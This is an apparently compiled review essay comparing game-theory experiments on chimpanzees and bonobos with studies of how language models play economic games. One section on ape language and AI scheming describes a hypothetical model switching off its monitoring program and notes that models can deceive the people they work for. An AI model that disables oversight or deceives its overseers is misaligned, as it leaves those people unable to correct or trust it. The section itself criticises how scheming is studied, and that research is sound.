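Selfish players of the ultimatum game should make and accept very small offers, but people mostly don't. In 2007 Keith Jensen, Call and Tomasello reported that chimpanzees do. According to the summary in *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano, 2021), the proposer chose between two fixed divisions of food and usually took the one that gave it more. Responders accepted any offer above zero, and some accepted offers of zero. Jensen and colleagues called the animals rational maximizers. A later study of chimpanzees and bonobos found the same.

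A responder in these experiments could refuse an offer only by doing nothing, sometimes for up to a minute. Apes find it hard to hold back, and an ape that accepted could move on sooner to the next trial and its food. The high acceptance rate may therefore partly measure impatience, which is a problem for construct validity.

Proctor and colleagues (2013) reached a different conclusion with tokens. The proposer passed its partner one of two kinds of token, which the partner could exchange with the experimenter to get food for both of them. Proposers often chose the token that stood for an equal split. But responders accepted every offer, and critics pointed out that nobody had trained them to refuse. If refusal is not a real possibility, a selfish proposer has no reason to share. The equal splits would then have to come from generosity or from misunderstanding the tokens, and we can't tell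 which from this experiment.

Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano made refusal easier by giving the responder something else to take. Their final test used six chimpanzees and three bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. The proposer slid a door to choose between two divisions of food. The responder then slid another door, one way to accept the division or the other way to reach a separate compartment. In half the sessions that compartment was empty. In the others it held a visible amount of food, and a responder who took it left the proposer with nothing.

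We can work out what a selfish proposer should do if it expects a selfish responder. Each pair of numbers gives the proposer's share first.

| Choice of offers | Food in the compartment | Best offer if the compartment is empty | Best offer if it holds food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–1 or 3–3 | 2 | 5–1 | 3–3 |
| 1–5 or 3–3 | 4 | 3–3 | 1–5 |

In the first row, a responder with two pieces waiting will refuse an offer of one, so the proposer should settle for keeping three. In the second row, the responder will refuse an offer of three, so even an entirely selfish proposer does best by keeping one piece and giving away five, which looks very generous.

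Proposers moved in the predicted direction, taking the larger share for themselves less often when the responder had an alternative. Responders used the alternative more often after a greedy offer. When the compartment was empty, they accepted nearly everything, as in the earlier experiments. The frequencies of these choices matched the predictions less well. In the second-row trials, bonobos chose three pieces for themselves over 90% of the time, whether or not the responder had four pieces waiting.

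These results show that "rational maximizer" can mean two things: an animal that simply grabs the larger visible pile, or one that works out which offers its partner will accept. The two behave alike when responders accept everything, so the earlier experiments could not distinguish them. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano suspect that proposers were reacting to past refusals rather than anticipating new ones, because reacting takes less thought. This is plausible, but if so, offers should have changed as refusals accumulated, and the researchers found no change across the test sessions.

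The experiment also did not show that apes object to unfairness, because an ape that refuses one grape in order to take two gives up nothing. A person who refuses $1 out of $10, by contrast, loses a dollar to deny the other player $9.

### Two chimpanzees competing to give

In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024), proposers chose the size of the offer. Each proposer had eight grapes and a stick for pushing some of them to the responder. Some sessions had one proposer. In others, two proposers competed, and the responder could accept only one offer. Five of the seven chimpanzees acted as proposers, and those five had learned in training what happens to an option they turn down.

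If players are selfish, a single proposer should offer one grape. Two proposers who offer at the same time should try to outbid each other, and in a single round neither should offer fewer than six. Human proposers in a similar competition soon gave almost everything away.

The chimpanzees matched neither prediction. They offered about three grapes on average when alone and about two and a half when competing, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The predictions were also wrong about how competition would affect the average offer.

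Competition did affect offers within sessions. The probability that a proposer offered more in the last trial than in the first was 0.57 with a rival and 0.37 without one. Proposers with a rival were also more likely to raise an offer after a refusal (0.51) than after an acceptance (0.29). They started lower than lone proposers, at 2.3 grapes compared with 3.5, so their offers could rise without being higher on average.

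When proposers took turns, the second could see the first offer before making its own. By the final session, a second proposer whose previous offer had failed outbid an offer of four grapes 44% of the time, but an offer of five only 19%. Self-interest doesn't explain such a large drop, because a proposer who outbids five with six still keeps two grapes, while one who loses gets none. Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees are reluctant to end up with less than their partner. They also consider whether large numbers of grapes were hard to compare, but responders picked the higher offer in 88% of trials with two proposers.

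The researchers point out that the stick may have allowed mistakes that earlier designs ruled out, so the lone proposers' three grapes may not be a sign of fairness. An animal that wants to give one grape but pushes clumsily will nearly always give too many, so its errors look like generosity. The same problem arises in any test where the selfish choice is at the end of the scale, including a dictator game played by a language model that is bad at arithmetic.

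### How the apparatus changes generosity

Results also conflict in other research on whether chimpanzees help each other. In one common task, an ape chooses between food for itself alone and the same food for itself plus some for a partner. Chimpanzees in several captive populations showed no preference. But chimpanzees often do help in tasks where they can unlock a door or pass a tool so that a partner can reach food.

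House, Silk and colleagues (2014), in *Task Design Influences Prosociality in Captive Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)*, looked for the reason by varying the payoffs and the complexity of the task within one research program. The chimpanzees stayed in their social group in Texas and were free to join in or walk away. In the simple version, a chimpanzee could pull a handle that raised two food bins, one within its own reach and one that only others could reach.

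When the puller would get nothing, it pulled in 15% of trials if a companion would get a piece of apple and in 5% if nobody would. It pulled in 7% when a piece of apple was visible but out of everyone's reach, so the sight of food doesn't explain much of the difference. The chimpanzees helped only rarely, and the result is based on roughly 11 pulls in 72 trials compared with 4 in 78. When the puller got one piece and its companions got three, it pulled every time, which is evidence against a strong dislike of getting less than others. That fits poorly with the reluctance to outbid in the grape experiment, though giving up one's own grapes is different from watching others receive free apple.

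House and colleagues then used a more complex apparatus, closer to the one in the choice tasks. They concluded that complexity may explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies. Extra parts and options might make a task too hard for chimpanzees to understand, or just less interesting to them. In either case, an experimenter who used only the complex version could wrongly attribute the apparatus's effect to how much chimpanzees care about others.

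### A game in which theory did well

Equilibrium theory had its best result with apes in the matching game, where it predicts that the matcher's prizes will affect only the mismatcher's choices. Martin and colleagues had pairs of chimpanzees play the game on touch screens for food.

| Game | Predicted rate of choosing right, mismatcher | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal prizes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
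| Unequal prizes | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Inspection game | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Two groups of people, one in Japan and one in Bossou, Guinea, played only the inspection game. Across both roles, chimpanzees were 0.02 away from equilibrium on average, and people were about 0.13 away. Practice doesn't seem to explain the difference. The chimpanzees played many more rounds and were used to touch screens, but they were also closer over their first 400 rounds, which is as many as the people played. Money doesn't explain it either, because the people in Bossou had strong incentives, those in Japan had none, and the two groups played alike.

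The chimpanzee pairs were mothers and their offspring, while the people were strangers. Martin and colleagues reply that relatives should compete less fiercely, which would move them away from equilibrium. A more serious caveat applies to the finding that chimpanzees adjusted faster than people (p = 0.04). When they analyzed learning, the researchers left out the quarter of sessions in which chimpanzees showed an extreme preference for one side of the screen.

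The overall rates are averaged over all sessions, so they could hide poor play. A chimpanzee that pressed only left in one session and only right in the next would average 0.50, but an attentive opponent could beat it every time. So even when the average rates match equilibrium, this is weaker evidence than it seems that each animal was hard to exploit.

Martin and colleagues offer an explanation based on the view that selection and practice, not reasoning, bring players to equilibrium. Chimpanzees chase each other in play, stalk prey and patrol borders, which all reward anticipating an opponent. Human children turn early to cooperative play with the help of language, which the experiment did not allow the human players to use. If the explanation is right, game theory should predict chimpanzees' behavior well in contests and people's behavior better in games that need coordination. The researchers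 call the explanation tentative, and one experiment can't rule out the many other differences between the two species as the cause.

The result also complicates Boesch's argument, because captive chimpanzees did better than people at a task as artificial as pressing squares on a screen. However, the design did meet some of Boesch's demands, since chimpanzees faced other chimpanzees and no human took part in the exchange.

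The experiment could not show how closely wild chimpanzees follow equilibrium when they patrol a border, and neither could the ultimatum games. Both compare theory with behavior in the laboratory, so they can show which theory fits captive apes, but not the theory error or the transfer gap for apes in the wild.

### Ape language and AI scheming

Boesch worried that poor tests make apes look less able than they are, but some earlier researchers overestimated apes. In the 1970s several teams taught apes to use signs, and some announced that the animals had begun to use language. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", admirers took this as a new compound word, though Washoe might have named the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace tried to teach a chimpanzee called Nim to form sentences, but after studying video recordings, he concluded that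 Nim was largely imitating the teachers or responding to their prompts.

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compare this episode with research on AI scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with those of the people in charge. They argue that the ape-language researchers were too quick to see human traits in another kind of agent, relied too much on anecdote and description, and had no strong theory of what they were looking for. They warn that research on scheming could repeat these mistakes, and recommend that researchers guard against each of them.

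Suppose a model in a test switches off the program that monitors it. A striking transcript of this is like the story of Washoe and the swan. To learn more, the tester would have to state in advance what a scheming model would do that a confused or obedient one would not, count how often the model does it, and repeat the test without any instruction that might have suggested the behavior. If the model switches off the monitor just as often when doing so doesn't help it reach its goal, scheming is a poor explanation.

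The comparison is a criticism of methods, and it leaves open whether models scheme. It also weakens some claims more than others. One well-documented case is enough to show that a model can deceive the people it works for, and a developer may reasonably act on that before anyone has measured how often it happens. The purchasing manager, deciding how closely to supervise an agent across thousands of contracts, does need to know how often it happens.

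## How do language models play economic games, compared with equilibrium?

A language model can play thousands of games in a day, so researchers have far more data on models than on apes. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. Each prompt described the rules in words, listed the play so far and asked for the next choice. It labeled the options with neutral letters such as J and F and stated the number of rounds, usually ten. The data cover 51,906 trials and 826,990 decisions.

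Affonso concludes that the models compete in similar ways but cooperate at very different rates. Scores for coordinating with another player ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, and scores for competitiveness from 0.28 to 0.38. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These rates are averages over ten games, in eight of which a selfish player should never cooperate. For comparison, people cooperate in about 37% of one-round prisoner's dilemmas.

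Part of this range comes from differences in opponents. The 16 mostly cheaper models played each other, while the nine most capable ones played only simple programmed strategies, once for each game and strategy. Most of the models respond strongly to what an opponent does. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8% of rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5% after its opponent had defected. Its opponents had cooperated 72% of the time. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of rounds overall, but its opponents had cooperated only half the time. If Opus's opponents had cooperated as often as Haiku's, Opus would have cooperated in about 49% of rounds. That calculation may overcorrect, since opponents also cooperate more with a model that cooperates. Large differences remain even among the 16 models that all played each other, whose rates ranged from 1.5% to 56.8%.

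Affonso also calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation, but the data support this claim less well. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's eight models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's six. The developer accounts for about 40% of the variance among the 25 models, as calculated from the published rates. Grouping the models at random, with the same group sizes, would account for 25% on average.

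Cooperation rates rose or fell a lot between versions. Cooperation by OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% of rounds (GPT-4o) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1) and 6.3% (GPT-5), while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and 56.8% (3). Neither trend reliably predicted the next release. GPT-5.4 cooperated in 48.4% of rounds, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 35.7%, compared with 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Both companies have since released newer models, which a firm would have to test separately.

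### Where equilibrium comes close

Models play closest to equilibrium in contests, which leave little room for generosity. Affonso reports that models from every developer came close to bidding their true value in the second-price auction, although Albayaydh and Zhao found that one of their two models rarely bid its exact value. The models also came close to the equilibrium of the matching game, which was to choose each letter half the time. The matching result is weak evidence, because a model that picked a letter without any thought would do the same. Unequal prizes, like those the chimpanzees faced, would be a harder test.

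A published equilibrium can also be wrong. Affonso's supplement describes a variant of the 11–20 game in which, if the two requests total more than 20, only the lower one is paid and ties are split. It gives the equilibrium as 15 each. But two requests of at least 11 always total more than 20, so only the lower request is ever paid in full, and a player whose opponent asks for 15 should ask for 14. The scores for strategic depth are based on five games, including this one, so they are a slightly unreliable measure of distance from equilibrium.

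Another of the five is the beauty contest, in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average can't exceed 100, so no guess above 66.7 makes sense. If everyone knows that, no guess above 44.4 makes sense either, and so on down to the equilibrium of 0. Level-k reasoning describes players who stop after k steps. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player assumes everyone else is at level 0 and guesses 33.3, a level-2 player responds to level 1 with 22.2, and a level-3 player responds to level 2 with 14.8. People average about 37, which suggests most take no more than two steps.

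*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites an experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which leading models guessed around 18. That is closer to equilibrium than people's guesses, but it isn't the best guess against people. If the others average 37, the winning number is about 25.

Teo's own experiments used Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models from Alibaba, in six sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. With some exceptions, larger models made lower guesses, as if they reasoned through more steps. The largest model was an exception and guessed 44.44 almost every time. This is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, so the model may have taken two steps from the highest possible number instead of from 50.

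Teo then asked whether the models adjust during a game. Groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game. Each player had 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to each member. The equilibrium contribution is zero. People start by contributing about half their tokens and then give roughly 0.9 tokens less each round, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose slightly at every model size. Even when the prompt pointed out the last round, the largest model nearly always contributed its usual amount. Teo concludes that such a model retrieves a level of reasoning that fits the general type of game and keeps using it, without updating its beliefs or reasoning backward from the end.

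The flat contributions are weaker support for this than they look, because each group consisted of copies of one model. If all four copies start with similar contributions, nothing prompts a change, whether or not the model can update. When Teo told the largest model what the others gave on average, it raised its own contribution by about half a token or more for each extra token they gave, much as people do. Mixing models that contribute a lot with models that contribute little would be a fairer test. The lack of a drop in the last round is better evidence, although Affonso's results show that this pattern doesn't hold for all newer models.

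### Where models cooperate more than equilibrium predicts

In a game with a known last round, backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round. Affonso's models departed from this in several ways.

| Model | Cooperation, round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
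| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round. GPT-5 Nano is the only model in the table that stays close to equilibrium throughout, and against many opponents this would earn it far fewer points than it could get. For example, a tit-for-tat opponent cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player that always defects earns 14 points over ten rounds. One that always cooperates earns 30, and one that defects only in the last round earns 32, the highest possible score. Gemini 3 Pro's pattern is therefore close to what a selfish player should do if it expects the opponent to return cooperation.

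Claude Opus 4.6 played the last round like any other. Affonso suggests that the model may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may simply not apply backward induction. Telling the model to earn as many points as possible would help separate the two explanations. Affonso registered tests with different stated goals but did not run them at scale.

Affonso also labels the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders, because they cooperated after at most 2.8% of an opponent's defections, compared with 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. This difference is small, and the measure is a poor test of a grudge, because even tit-for-tat never cooperates right after a defection. A better test is whether a model resumes cooperating once its opponent does.

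In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, play ten rounds against an opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated in all the others. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection unless the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 is probably more forgiving, since it cooperates 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperates, so it can rarely keep punishing an opponent for an earlier defection.

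Results in public goods games are just as varied. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, put five copies of a model in a group for 20 rounds and repeated this five times for each of six models. Every player had 20 tokens a round, and each contributed token returned 0.32 to every member, so the selfish choice was again to give nothing. Without communication, the average contributions were:

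- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 12.0 tokens
- Claude Sonnet 4.5: 10.0
- GPT-4o: 9.95
- DeepSeek V3: 8.44
- Grok 3: 1.52
- Qwen Plus: 0

The equilibrium prediction matched one model's play exactly and another's closely. Claude scored 100% on the researchers' headline measure, the share of rounds with any contribution at all, although it kept half its tokens. The measure was also unstable. Under the same no-communication condition, Gemini contributed something in 96% of cases in one experiment and 55.5% in another.

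Letting players send public messages raised the average share of contributions that were above zero from 59% to 92%. If everyone were selfish, this should have no effect, because the messages aren't binding and contributing still loses money.

In the dictator game, models often depart further from the selfish prediction than people do. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2025) tested eight models, mostly small or older, with ten neutral versions of the instructions. Most of them usually split the money equally, and when they didn't, they gave away more than half more often than less than half. One of these was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cooperated in only 8.3% of rounds in Affonso's games. If the dictator game and Affonso's games both measured a general concern for others, the same model should not rank near the top in one and near the bottom in the other.

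### Ultimatum offers and open negotiation

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, used ten language models to repeat an experiment from villages in northeast India, asking each model 150 times per condition. The original sums to be divided ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages, and the researchers added a condition with 200,000 rupees. They reused the original instructions, which spell out the equilibrium argument for offering as little as possible. The villagers had offered 19% on average.

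Even when the prompt included the equilibrium argument, GPT-5.1 offered 45% of the sum, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 37%. DeepSeek-R1 offered 4%, and its most common offer was a single rupee. Playing close to equilibrium would again earn less against people. If their envy followed the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, a proposer would earn an average of 29% of the sum by offering 4%, and 55% by offering 45%.

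The villagers offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Among the models, only Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older one, did this consistently, and its offers averaged 2%. Testers therefore can't assume that an agent handling a large contract will respond to the amount as people do.

Five models, including GPT-5.1, gave less in the dictator game than in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse the offer. This makes strategic sense. The other five, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game, which Polachek and colleagues interpret as a failure to distinguish the games. The prompts may be partly responsible, because the ultimatum prompt contained a longer argument for a minimal offer. Every prompt also included an instruction to respond as if human, so the results mix the models' own tendencies with their portrayal of people.

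In Liang and Xu's supply-contract talks, models negotiated in ordinary language instead of only naming a share. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains before discounting for delay. But they took longer to agree than equilibrium predicts, and at the discount rates in the prompts, the delay reduced the gains by 21% to 34%.

The weakest models came closest to equilibrium in speed, taking 2.75 rounds compared with 3.25 for the strongest. But their contracts captured 91.0% of the possible gains, compared with 98.9% for the strongest models. A firm that chose agents by how closely their timing matched the theory would end up with agents whose contracts captured less of the gains.

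Capability did not determine who got the gains either. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other developers' models, the smallest share of any top model in the seller's role.

Liang and Xu's high agreement rate may partly reflect the setup. A deal could always benefit both sides, so an agent that agrees too readily would look nearly perfect. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) covers 15,000 negotiations between five leading models, including some in which no price could benefit both sides. In those, the models sometimes accepted deals at a loss instead of walking away. Like Albayaydh and Zhao, the paper points to training that rewards agreeable text as an explanation.

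### Where equilibrium makes no single prediction

In the Battle of the Sexes game, two players want to choose the same activity but prefer different ones. In Akata and colleagues' version, a player gets 10 points if both choose its favorite, 7 if both choose the other's, and nothing if they choose differently. Agreeing on either activity is an equilibrium. People who play repeatedly often take turns getting their favorite.

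GPT-4 kept choosing its own favorite against an opponent that alternated. It averaged 5 points a round, when following the pattern would have averaged 8.5. It could predict the opponent's moves correctly from the fifth round, but it did not use those predictions when choosing. Coordination improved when it was prompted to state a prediction before each choice. Affonso's coordination scores combine six games, so they don't show whether newer models take turns without such a prompt.

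Affonso's models also played a game in which two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if the demands total more than 100. Any pair of demands that adds up to 100 is an equilibrium, including 90 and 10. The models' average demands ranged from 32 to 51. Someone could have predicted this fairly well by assuming that the models would ask for about half, or a little less, but that assumption comes from observing similar players, not from the payoffs. Models that cooperated a lot in other games did not demand less in this one.

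The folk theorem permits many levels of cooperation when a game has no known end, but it still implies that such a game can support more cooperation than one with a fixed end. Consistent with this, the largest model in Teo's study contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the prompt gave a probability of another round instead of a fixed number of rounds. The smaller models showed no difference.

### Whether longer reasoning makes models more selfish

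Several studies from 2025 suggest that reasoning makes language models less cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated in 96% of one-round public goods games when it answered directly. When it wrote out five or six steps of reasoning first, the rate fell by about 60%, and further steps did not restore it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length often failed to sustain cooperation in public goods games, while ordinary models did better.

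The newer evidence is less consistent. Affonso tested two models with and without an extended thinking mode and found little difference in cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at a rate of 39.3% with extended thinking and 39.8% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 26.5% and 28.5%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cooperated more than the related DeepSeek V3 (36.6% versus 31.0%).

These findings may be compatible because the ordinary versions in Affonso's study also wrote out some reasoning before most choices, so the study compared some reasoning with more reasoning. GPT-4o's whole drop came with the first few steps of reasoning, so reasoning beyond that might make little difference.

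This can't be the full explanation, though. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models played the prisoner's dilemma after learning how similar the other player was to them. Google's Gemini responded in much the same way at four levels of reasoning effort, including one where it gave only a decision. The main difference was a sharper switch between defecting and cooperating when it reasoned the most.

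Turning reasoning off doesn't guarantee cooperation either. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Gemma-3-12B and two Llama models cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning. But GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cooperated 87% of the time when it saw no history and only 25% when it could see the last 80 rounds, a drop that short games would not have revealed.

Reasoning seems to improve a model's grasp of a game. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025), reasoning models' estimates of the payoff from a game were closer to the theoretical values than other models' estimates. A selfish model that understands the payoffs better has more reason to give nothing in a single public goods round, but also more reason to cooperate until near the end of a repeated game with an opponent that returns cooperation. So more reasoning should not always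 lead to less cooperation, even in a selfish model.

Self-interest can't explain every failure to cooperate. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) gave agents a task in which they lost nothing by sharing information. OpenAI's o3 still treated information as something to trade, and described one piece as "a great bargaining chip". A theorist looking only at the payoffs would not have predicted this, because withholding the information earned the agent nothing. It looks like a habit carried over from situations where bargaining is rewarded.

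### Whether models recite textbook games

Models are trained on many textbooks and articles that discuss the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game, so a model could give the textbook answer without working anything out. If so, its play in a standard game would be weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar contract. Models could also recite different things, such as the equilibrium or what people did in experiments. In its written reasoning about how to split 20 rupees in the ultimatum game, DeepSeek-R1 derived the equilibrium offer of one rupee, then recalled from studies that people refuse low offers, and considered offering around five.

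*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) uses prisoner's dilemma tournaments to argue that models reason. Models faced opponents they could not have met in training, including other models. They played in distinct styles, and their written explanations sometimes described adapting to an opponent. The unfamiliar opponents are the best evidence, because distinct styles could come from different training texts and a written explanation may not describe the real cause of a choice.

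Researchers commonly change a game's numbers or labels to test whether a model is reasoning or reciting a memorized answer, but the results often can't distinguish the two. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that cooperation stayed about the same when the payoffs changed, and even when the prompt gave only their order. The order of the payoffs defines a prisoner's dilemma, so a model that recites and a model that reasons would both pass. Changing the order is more informative. Akata and colleagues gradually altered the payoffs in the Battle of the Sexes until the other activity gave GPT-4 the higher payoff, and GPT-4 changed its choice to match. This suggests that even that older model was responding to the payoffs, although it still never took turns.

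Newly generated games are the most direct test. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports perfect accuracy on textbook games but much lower accuracy on games with randomly generated payoffs. Adding solved examples to the prompt reduced success on two-by-two games from 34% to 10%, which suggests that the model matched the examples' form instead of learning the method.

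Models improved after training on fresh games. They solved about 95% of three-by-three games hidden inside larger tables when step-by-step elimination of bad options could remove the extra rows and columns. They failed when the researchers filled the extra rows and columns at random, so their learning was still fairly narrow.

A strong current model can surely solve a two-by-two game when asked for the equilibrium, but it is less clear whether it will do so unasked while playing. A tester could check this by raising the reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 3 to 6 and the lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to 2, without changing the rest of the prompt. Cooperation would then pay more whatever the other player did. A model that still defected would be responding to the familiar story, so neither its play in the standard game nor an equilibrium derived from the payoffs would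 predict well what it does in a real contract.

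## Does a model behave the same when the same game is described differently?

A game-theoretic forecast is derived from the payoffs, so it stays the same whatever story surrounds them. Language models often respond to the story as well. In an experiment by Lorè and Heydari (2024), GPT-4 played the prisoner's dilemma under several cover stories. It never cooperated in 300 trials set at a business meeting between chief executives, but it cooperated in about 296 of 300 when the story was about friends seeking a compromise. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed these counts from published charts, so they are approximate, but no plausible error in reading the charts would eliminate the difference.

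The purchasing manager's trial negotiations are therefore a guide to other negotiations only to the extent that the agent's behavior depends on the payoffs and not on how the negotiation is described.

### How to measure portability

*Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (Dong, Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) divides a situation into x, which is everything that affects the payoffs, and z, which is everything else. In the ultimatum game, x includes the sum of money, the allowed offers and the consequences of a refusal. z includes the name the prompt gives the proposer, such as "Player A" or "Employee 47".

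Suppose the agent's user cares only about x, and each x has a single best way to act. An agent that always acts in the user's interest must then ignore z. If its behavior changes with z, it serves the user badly under at least one description. But an agent can also ignore z and still serve the user badly. For example, an agent that offers nothing in every ultimatum game is perfectly portable but may negotiate very badly.

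For each game, the researchers prepared 40 descriptions, nearly all written by ChatGPT, and combined each with many randomly drawn payoffs. They pooled a model's answers to some of the descriptions, fitted a linear rule that predicts its choice from x alone, and used this imported rule to predict the model's choices under a description they had left out. For comparison, they fitted a home rule to part of the data from the left-out description and used it to predict the same choices. If the model ignores z, the two rules should be the same apart from sampling error.

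The researchers compared the rules by total variation distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. In an invented example, the model plays 100 dictator games and gives either half the money or nothing in each.

| Prediction and choice | Home rule | Imported rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted half, gave half | 50 | 58 |
| Predicted half, gave nothing | 10 | 32 |
| Predicted nothing, gave half | 10 | 2 |
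| Predicted nothing, gave nothing | 30 | 8 |

The differences between the columns are 8, 22, 8 and 22, which add up to 60. Half of that, as a share of 100 games, gives a distance of 0.30. The distance is 0 when the columns are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. It is also the most that the two rules' average scores can differ, if each prediction gets a score between 0 and 1 based on how it compares with the choice. Here the home rule is right 80 times and the imported rule 66 times, a difference of only 0.14.

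### Lotteries carry over better than trust

The study covered seven one-shot tasks: the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, the beauty contest, a choice between two lotteries, and two-by-two matrix games with random payoffs. GPT-4.1-nano, Gemma-3-12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1 completed all seven, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The average distance was 0.349.

| Task | Possible answers | Average distance |
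|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | 2 | 0.052 |
| Matrix games | 2 | about 0.20 |
| Beauty contest | up to 51 | about 0.20 |
| Public goods | up to 2,001 | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum | up to 200,001 | 0.480 |
| Dictator | up to 2,001 | 0.525 |
| Trust | up to 10,001 | 0.525 |

By this measure, behavior was least portable in the games that involve fairness and trust. That makes sense, because a lottery has no other player, while the story in a trust game gives the model information about its partner. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation. They mentioned expected value in over 99% of lottery choices, and fairness in 96% of public goods games and 89% of ultimatum games.

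The 70-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 8-billion-parameter version, with an average distance of 0.328 compared with 0.308. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326. The distance fell from about 0.33 to 0.07 in matrix games but rose from about 0.44 to 0.53 in the ultimatum game. Reasoning may have raised it there by giving the models more opportunity to build on what the story suggested would be fair.

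The researchers also tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In matrix games its distance was 0.049, and it chose an action that belongs to at least one Nash equilibrium in 99.5% of cases. The other models, without step-by-step reasoning, did so in 64% to 85% of cases. Choosing at random would do so in about 62.5%, because both actions belong to some equilibrium in roughly a quarter of random two-by-two games. But DeepSeek-R1 played only the lottery, beauty contest and matrix tasks, so we don't know whether a reasoning model is more portable in the games where the others did worst.

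### Is the pattern about fairness?

In the table, the four least portable games also have the most possible answers, which suggests another explanation. To calculate the distance, Dong and colleagues sorted the predictions into 20 bins but did not bin the model's choices. When there are thousands of possible gifts, few choices are identical, so the distance is close to the share of cases in which the two rules' predictions fall into different bins. Predictions of $520 and $560 may then count as complete disagreement. With only two possible answers, many such disagreements cancel out.

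The difference looks smaller on a more familiar measure, typical prediction error. The imported rule's error was only about 1% larger than the home rule's with step-by-step reasoning, and 3% larger without it. The gap was smallest for lotteries (0.3%) and largest for the ultimatum game (3.6%), which fits the fairness explanation. But matrix games (2.6%) were close to the trust game (2.9%).

When the researchers replaced the linear rules with more flexible ones, the average distance rose to as much as 0.611, so the linear rules don't explain the large distances. The gap in prediction error stayed around 2%, which suggests that much of the distance comes from small differences between the fitted rules. The study gives good evidence that descriptions matter, but weaker evidence that they matter most in social games. Rerunning the dictator game with three permitted gifts would be a simple way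 to test the second claim.

Even a modest effect of wording is a problem for a tester who uses only one prompt. Using the description as well as the payoffs to predict choices explained an extra 3.4 percentage points of the variation with reasoning and 7.6 without it. If we use those figures for r in the earlier formula for repeated answers, 1,000 answers to one description give about as much information as 29 independent choices with reasoning and 13 without.

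The stories may also have been relevant to the choice. In the basic ultimatum game the other player is an anonymous participant, while in one rewritten version the two players are splitting the advance for a book they wrote together. In one version of the trust game, the money sits in the account of a company that both players run. A fair-minded person would probably offer a co-author more than a stranger, and people in the dictator game are less generous with money they have earned. For such a person, who earned the money is relevant to the choice. Some of the measured failures of portability may therefore be reasonable responses to a change in the situation. A firm might want its agent to treat a supplier of ten years differently from a new one. But a theorist who derives behavior from the money alone will miss these differences, whether or not they are reasonable.

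### Newer models, with and without a story

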